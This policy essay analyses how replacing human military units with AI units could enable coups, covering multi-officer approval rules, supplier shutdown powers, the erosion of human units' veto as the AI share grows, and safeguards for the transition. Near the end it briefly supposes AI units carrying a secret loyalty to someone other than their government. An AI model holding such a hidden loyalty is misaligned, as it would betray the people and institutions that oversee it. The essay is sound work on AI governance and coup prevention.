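Under Forethought's principle, no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. One way to apply this is to divide the AI units among several commanders. But if most human units would stand aside, even a tenth of the army could be enough for one of them to stage a coup.

Dividing the units does not limit a president who can give orders to all the commanders. To limit him, the system would need to require approval from several people before AI units could do certain things, such as operate in the capital. With five officers who each have a 20% chance of agreeing to an unlawful order and a 10% chance of being out of reach in an emergency, the results depend on how many must agree:

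| Who must approve | Chance that a plotter gets approval | Chance that an emergency order fails because too few officers are in reach |
|---|---|---|
| **One named officer** | 20% | 10% |
| **Any three of the five** | 6% | 1% |
| **All five** | 0.03% | 41% |
| **Any one of the five** | 67% | Almost zero |

Requiring approval from any three of the five officers is better than relying on one officer, both for stopping a plotter and for responding to an attack. Requiring all five gives the strongest protection against a plotter, but it would often leave the army unable to respond to an attack. Letting each of the five approve alone gives much weaker protection against a plotter than relying on one officer, because the plotter needs to find only one of the five who will agree.

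These figures assume that the officers decide independently. If the same president chose all five for their loyalty to him, they might all agree or all refuse, and the chance of approval could be close to 20% under every rule. The officers also need a way to learn an order's purpose without relying on the plotter or a single AI adviser.

The United States already has a rule of this kind for its land-based nuclear missiles, which two officers in a launch center must launch together. The rule protects against a rogue officer, but not against the president, who has sole authority to order a launch. The officers check that the order is authentic, not whether the president should have given it. A similar rule for AI units would stop a president only if the officers had the right and the duty to judge whether an order was lawful.

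A court could judge that more independently, because a president usually cannot dismiss judges at will, but courts are slow. An American court already approves secret surveillance for national security, but in an emergency the attorney general can authorize surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days. If the same rule applied to AI units, a coup could be over before the judges saw the case. A judge on call at all hours could help, especially if AI units needed approval only for operations inside the country, which should be rare enough for a court to handle.

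The person with the most reason to remove these safeguards may also have the power to do so. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power. It still thinks safeguards would reduce the risk, partly because some leaders consider a coup only when they see a clear opportunity. It also argues that powerful people who do not yet know who would gain from a coup have good reason to accept rules that restrain all of them.

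### Who selects the officers?

A post gives its holder a veto only if plotters cannot quickly replace him. On October 20, 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. Robert Bork, the next in line, carried out the order. The two refusals delayed Nixon by only a few hours. They also caused a public outcry that helped end his presidency the following year, but a president who had already used AI units to close the legislature might have less to fear from an outcry.

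In the earlier example, an officer has a 20% chance of agreeing to an unlawful order. If a president could dismiss each officer who refused and immediately appoint another, the chance that at least one of the first ten would agree would be 89%. He would do better still by choosing someone loyal to him in the first place.

The planned American command for autonomous warfare shows how such appointments work now. The Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command would put the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. The two officials setting it up report directly to Hegseth, and according to their memo, he can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

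The president can relieve a four-star commander without the Senate's agreement, and an acting commander could take over at once, although the Senate has to confirm a permanent replacement. The commander might therefore have a real veto over a coup by another general but almost none over a self-coup by the president.

The new headquarters also conflicts with Forethought's principle, because it concentrates programs that different services now control. The danger is small while drones need pilots. The command's stated mission is also largely to build and sustain unmanned equipment, and the command may not direct most of the units that use that equipment. If those units later became AI-operated and came under its direct command, its commander would matter much more.

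A government could make a veto harder to remove by dividing the power to appoint and dismiss its holders. For example, the president might choose two of five approving officers, the legislature two and the supreme court one. Dismissals could also take effect only after 30 days, with no acting replacement in the meantime, so plotters who needed a more cooperative officer would have to wait and would lose the advantage of surprise.

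Officers whom the president cannot easily remove could block lawful orders or demand favors in return for their approval, and in a war the president might need to replace an incompetent one immediately. Limiting their veto to operations inside the country would reduce these risks, because they could not block the defense of the border. They could still obstruct a government trying to put down a real coup, which is one reason to give the decision to a majority of five officers rather than to one.

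### Suppliers who can switch a service off

Some people with power over military systems are not in the military. In September 2022, Elon Musk declined a request to extend coverage of Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, to Crimea, where Ukraine needed it for an attack on the Russian fleet.

An AI company's power to block a coup depends on where its model runs. If the military reaches the model through the company's computers, the company may be able to switch it off within minutes, and the military might need weeks to adapt another model. If the model runs on the military's computers, the company may control only the updates, which the AI units could do without for the length of a coup. In either case, the service usually continues if the company does nothing, so its executives would have to recognize the coup from far away and decide to intervene.

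NSPM-11 is meant to take this power away from suppliers. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), agencies must ensure that nobody without prior approval can disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. As The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* points out, a company could not withdraw a model on its own even if it had safety concerns about the model's military use. The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their AI. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that observers largely see this as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic, which it had blacklisted as a supply-chain risk.

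The government has good reasons for such a rule. Soldiers could die if a supplier switched off their systems during a battle, and an executive who could do so would have great power without holding public office. He might use it to help a coup by disabling the AI units defending the government. The rule protects against that, but in a self-coup the officials who could approve a shutdown might answer to the president staging it.

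Buying from several companies, which both Forethought and the memorandum favor, also weakens each supplier's veto. If other companies' models can do the same job, one company can't stop an operation by withdrawing its own in protest. A government could keep suppliers as a last safeguard, without leaving the decision to one executive, by letting a court order all of them to suspend AI units inside the country. The companies would not need authority to decide for themselves whether a coup was under way, but the judges would have to reach them in time.

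## How does the danger change while human units are being replaced?

An officer who withholds approval, or a judge who orders suppliers to suspend the AI units, can stop plotters only if the plotters cannot get around the decision. If they ignore it, human units have to enforce it, and an army that is replacing people has fewer human units each year. Those units gradually lose their power to stop a coup, and they may lose it in the capital years before the rest of the country.

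### From 10% to 60%

In this example, an army's AI units grow from 10% to 60% of its effective force. One person controls all the AI units, each human unit decides for itself, and the coup threshold stays at 0.6, as in the earlier example about officers' expectations.

| AI share of the force | Human force that must stay out to block a coup by the AI bloc | Human force that must fight if the AI units need no help | Chance an undecided officer gives a coup by human units if the AI bloc is loyal |
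|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | More than 44% | 11% | 33% |
| **25%** | More than 53% | 33% | 20% |
| **40%** | More than 67% | 67% | Zero |
| **60%** | Cannot block it | Cannot match it | Zero |

In theory, the human units keep a veto until the AI share reaches 60%, when the AI bloc can bypass them. If the AI units can carry out the coup without help, the veto ends at 50%, because the bloc is then as strong as all the human units together. In practice, the veto could fail much sooner. In the earlier example, officers who needed even odds of success joined a coup once the bloc behind it reached 20%. The veto therefore becomes unreliable somewhere between 10% and 25%, without any visible warning.

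In the last column, the officers' chance falls to zero at 40%, so a loyal AI bloc protects the government from its generals before it is strong enough to replace them. The period between 40% and 60% is also the last in which the generals could stop the president, though a president who feared only his generals might think it the safest.

### The capital changes first

AI units can make up a much larger share of the forces near the capital than of the army as a whole. Suppose the army has 100 equal units, and 20 of them are close enough to the capital to matter on the first day of a coup. The government sends many of its early AI units there to guard ministries and palaces.

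| National AI share | AI units among the 20 near the capital | AI share near the capital |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 6 | 30% |
| **25%** | 12 | 60% |
| **40%** | 15 | 75% |
| **60%** | 18 | 90% |

If the same threshold applies locally, the AI bloc can seize the capital alone when its national share is only 25%.

An AI bloc that can take the capital may not be able to hold it. When AI units make up 25% of the national force, there are still 67 human units elsewhere, and 25 of them could match the whole AI bloc if they fought. The regular army reversed a coup by the presidential guard this way in Burkina Faso in 2015. But plotters who hold the capital are well placed to "make a fact", or convince other units that the coup will succeed, and they may also hold the president. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard* (Matthews 2025) found that coups from 1950 to 2017 were more likely to succeed when plotters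 captured the leader, and that capture was less likely where a presidential guard protected him. A guard of AI units would protect him only if its controller was not the plotter.

### Why officers might act early

Officers who expect these changes have a reason to stage a coup while they still can. The government could promise to keep them on, pay them well and never use the AI units against them. But once the AI units were strong enough, nobody could make the government keep its promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would prefer a deal to a fight, but the deal fails because one side will later be able to break it.

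Robert Powell (not the Powell who studied counterbalancing) works out in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004) how fast power has to shift before such deals must fail. Fighting destroys some of what there is to share, so the amounts the two sides could each secure by force add up to less than the total. If one side's amount is set to grow by more than this difference in a single period, peaceful bargaining breaks down, even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is. *War as a Commitment Problem* applies the same reasoning to preventive war, in which a country attacks a rising rival before the rival becomes too strong.

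Suppose control of the state is worth 100, and a coup destroys 20 of that whoever wins. When AI makes up 10% of the force, officers think their own coup has a one-in-three chance of succeeding, so it is worth a third of the remaining 80 to them, or about 27.

- **Straight to 40%.** The officers' chance will fall to zero, and the government will be able to secure 80 by force. It will therefore leave them 20 at most, and they do better to strike now.
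- **To 25%, then 40%.** After the first step, the officers' chance is 20% and the government can secure 64. That leaves up to 36 for the officers, which is enough to buy them off. By then a coup is worth only 16 to them, so an offer of up to 20 can also get them to accept the second step.

Replacing human units in two steps can avoid a coup that the same replacement would provoke if done in one, because going more slowly makes a deal possible. A deal could still fail if officers misjudge their chances or distrust the first payment.

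*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) studies a similar problem in new democracies that inherit a strong army. Soldiers expect the government to cut the army as soon as it safely can, so the government can win their support only with current pay, which may not be enough. A foreign threat helps because soldiers can then believe the government will keep needing them. AI units would weaken that reassurance, because once they could defend the country, a foreign threat would give the government a reason to replace soldiers faster.

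Officers have often staged coups when leaders moved against them. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who was abroad. The army refused to follow the new chief, and within 17 hours it had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. ADF Magazine's *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023) describes a slower conflict, in which President Mohamed Bazoum reduced the size of his guard and began to examine its budget before its commander overthrew him. Bazoum had also removed the military chief of staff that April, and the dismissed general helped rally the rest of the military behind the coup.

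Harkness (2018), in *Statistical Tests*, found that African countries whose leaders rebuilt a diverse officer corps around one ethnic group after independence had nearly four times as many coup attempts as others. Later, when elections brought in leaders from outside the group that dominated the army, the likelihood of a coup rose from under 25% to 66%. These officers feared losing their posts to rivals, and ethnic conflict raised the stakes, so the figures probably overstate how officers would react to being replaced by machines.

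### When leaders move against officers

Purges can provoke coups, but Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that leaders attempt them when officers are temporarily weak. In Sudduth's model, officers have a chance *p*₁ of winning a coup now and would have a chance *p*₂ later if the leader left them alone. A purge of size *c* reduces the later chance to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). Officers tolerate the purge as long as this is at least *p*₁, because they would do no better by striking now. If their chance is 10% this year and would recover to 30% next year, the leader can safely purge enough of them to keep their chance at 10%. If *p*₁ is higher than *p*₂, they strike at once, whether or not the leader purges anyone.

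Sudduth tested this on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Leaders who had come to power in a coup faced an unusually low risk of another for about three years. They were also more likely than other leaders to purge officers during roughly their first six years. Across all the leaders, purges were more likely, and reached higher ranks, when the risk of a coup was below its usual level for that country. The finding covers only dictatorships, and Sudduth estimated the risk with a statistical model because nobody can observe what officers could have done.

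After a purge, the leader promotes new officers, who may in time become as dangerous as the old ones. But if AI units replace a brigade, there are no new officers to promote, so the officer corps never regains the strength it lost. Officers who understood this would have less reason to wait than the officers in Sudduth's model. A leader would therefore want to start replacing units when the officers were especially weak, or to present each step as temporary.

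The weeks after a failed coup would be a good time for a president to buy AI units for his palace. Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, found that dictators tended to add forces to counterbalance the army after failed coups, though the effect was moderate. If no officers objected to the purchase at such a moment, their silence would be poor evidence that they approved.

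Each replacement that meets no resistance may also make the next one easier. *Double-Edged Swords* (Sudduth 2026) explains that when a leader purges senior officers and nobody retaliates, the remaining officers conclude that he is too strong to challenge. Purges in the previous three years reduced the likelihood of a successful attempt to remove a leader by nearly 13%.

### Could officers accept it?

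Many armies have shrunk without a coup. The American armed forces lost about a third of their active-duty personnel during the 1990s, and their officers retired or found other work. Most of the thousands of job cuts that the US Army announced in 2024 were to posts that were already empty (Baldor 2024, *Army to slash thousands of jobs in major revamp for future wars*). Costa Rica disbanded its military in 1949 and became one of the most stable democracies in the region.

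Some officers and other career soldiers would gain from the change, which gives them a stake in the new force. South Korea plans a much more automated military because the number of 20-year-old men available for service is set to fall from 332,000 in 2019 to 120,000 in 2043. Song (2026), in a series for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that the defense ministry wants about 30 times its current drone strength by 2040. Over the same period, the share of conscripts among active-duty personnel would fall from 60% to 37%, while officers and career sergeants would rise from 40% to 63%. *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the Army's new technicians will advise commanders on how to use autonomous systems.

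Governments can also make the terms more believable. A pension already paid into an independent fund is safer than a promise of future salaries. Spreading the cuts among the services would avoid leaving one of them with a grievance as strong as that of Niger's guard, but it would give every service a milder version of it. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, points out that countries sometimes limit their own future strength to reassure a rival, for example by creating demilitarized zones. A government could similarly agree to keep AI units out of the capital.

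In an established democracy, these arguments probably outweigh the fear that officers will stage a coup to save their jobs. They are much less reassuring about the danger to the government from whoever controls the AI units. Contented officers are less likely to rebel, but their units are still replaced, and a president who hoped to bypass the officers would have good reason to replace them slowly and pay them well.

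When South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, many of the soldiers held back, and lawmakers voted within hours to end martial law. AI units under his orders might not have held back, so a country that replaces its soldiers with such units might lose this restraint.

### Which units go first

Two armies with the same AI share can leave their human units with very different powers, depending on whom the AI units have replaced.

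| What AI replaces first | Power to stop a coup by refusing | Power to stop a coup by resisting |
|---|---|---|
| **Front-line units** | Stays with the capital garrison and support crews | Weakens, because AI units hold much of the heavy weaponry |
| **Capital garrison** | Disappears early in the place plotters most need | Depends on human units that have to travel to the capital |
| **Support services** | Combat soldiers can still refuse, but support crews can't | Stays strong until AI replaces combat units too |

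Replacing front-line troops first preserves the veto best. It also saves the most lives, which gives armies at war their own reason to do it. Ukraine's former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants humanoid-like robots on the battlefield within six months, according to *Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots* (Livingstone, 2026). South Korea's defense minister wants to cut the troops guarding the border from about 22,000 to about 6,000 by around 2040, with AI watching for intruders and mobile troops responding. The danger of replacing the front line first comes when a war ends, because the government then has to decide where to station a large AI force that no longer has a front to hold.

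A president who fears his own guard has an obvious reason to replace the capital garrison first, since AI guards would not resent a budget cut as the guard in Niger did. But this order of replacement gives whoever controls the AI units military superiority in the capital with the smallest share of the national force. It is the most dangerous order if the president himself controls them.

Replacing support services with AI first would change little immediately, because soldiers would still have to agree to storm a ministry. But the army would lose its second line of defense, the crews who could ground the machines by refusing to service them, just before AI replaced the soldiers and made that defense necessary. For now, repair work seems likely to stay with people for longer than carrying supplies. *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs* (Lawrence,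 2026) describes an AI system the US Army is testing that helps soldiers find repair instructions and record faults for their supervisors to check. In a later article in the Korean series, Song notes that the US Marine Corps created a battalion in June 2026 just to maintain large drones.

### Going back

Early steps are easy to reverse. In August 2026 the US Army was phasing out a fairly new battalion of drones and robots under a "back-to-basics" policy, according to TechRadar's *US Army is phasing out its futuristic drone and robot assault battalion*. The Army could do this because it still had plenty of soldiers trained to fight without these machines.

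Later steps are harder because experience takes a long time to rebuild. Since 2022 Xi Jinping has removed five of the six generals on China's top military commission, including two of the country's few commanders with combat experience. Sudduth expects that developing younger officers to replace such people will take several years. Iraq recovered faster in 1987 and 1988, when Saddam Hussein stopped purging competent officers and began promoting them on merit, but he still had a large army with years of combat experience. An army that had stopped recruiting lieutenants fifteen years earlier would have almost nobody ready to command a battalion.

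Reservists could fill some of the gap, and South Korea plans to rely on them more. But they would be too slow to stop a coup in its first hours, and their skills would fade unless they kept training. Without reservists, a government that discovered a secret loyalty in its AI units would have to either keep using units that might overthrow it or switch them off and leave the country almost undefended.

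### Rules for the transition

Forethought's principle is that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Applying it would require a numerical limit on the AI units under one commander, with a separate limit near the capital. With only a national limit of 10, a commander in the example of 100 units could put all 10 AI units near the capital and command half of the 20 units there. These limits would require the army to set up extra headquarters and would make it harder to concentrate forces in a war.

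The United States is creating two commands for autonomous systems at once. One is Hegseth's new command, which *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes as a response to slow purchasing. The other is the Army's Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, which a memo of October 1 ordered, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026). Two commands are safer than one only if at least one would refuse an unlawful order given to both, and both are ultimately under the president.

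A defense secretary could abolish a ceiling that was only department policy, but the legislature would have to vote to abolish one written into law. Forethought argues that a leader cannot remove some safeguards alone, such as terms of service that the technology itself enforces. For example, AI units could reject orders from any commander but their own until several separate authorities approved a transfer of command.

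A government could keep most of the units near the capital human-crewed by allowing no more than 4 of the 20 there to be AI units. The local AI share could not then exceed 20%, even when 60 of the army's 100 units were AI-operated. The other 56 AI units could still march on the capital, but people would see them coming. The rule would also keep 16 human units near the capital when the army might want them elsewhere.

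A human garrison can also stage a coup, as Niger's guard did, so a government might divide garrison duty between the army and the police. It should preferably use existing units, since De Bruin found that creating a new force raises the odds of a coup attempt in the following year. A president could undo this rule by ordering the garrison to move, but the order would be hard to keep secret and would warn everyone else.

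The government could have to win a legislative vote before the AI share of the armed forces passed each of three thresholds, such as 10%, 25% and 40%. This would be in addition to any rule that several officers must approve operations inside the country. Votes would slow the army down in an arms race and could reveal its strength to foreign enemies. Legislators would also need an independent estimate of the AI units' share of effective force, both overall and near the capital.

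A legislature loyal to the president could approve every step in advance, and an emergency law could suspend the votes. Requiring the legislature's consent is most useful at the early steps, while enough human units remain to enforce a refusal. At 60% replacement, a president who controlled the AI units could ignore the legislature or close it. A vote to undo a step would also have little effect without soldiers to take over from the AI units, so the law would have to make the army keep enough trained soldiers to reverse its most recent step.
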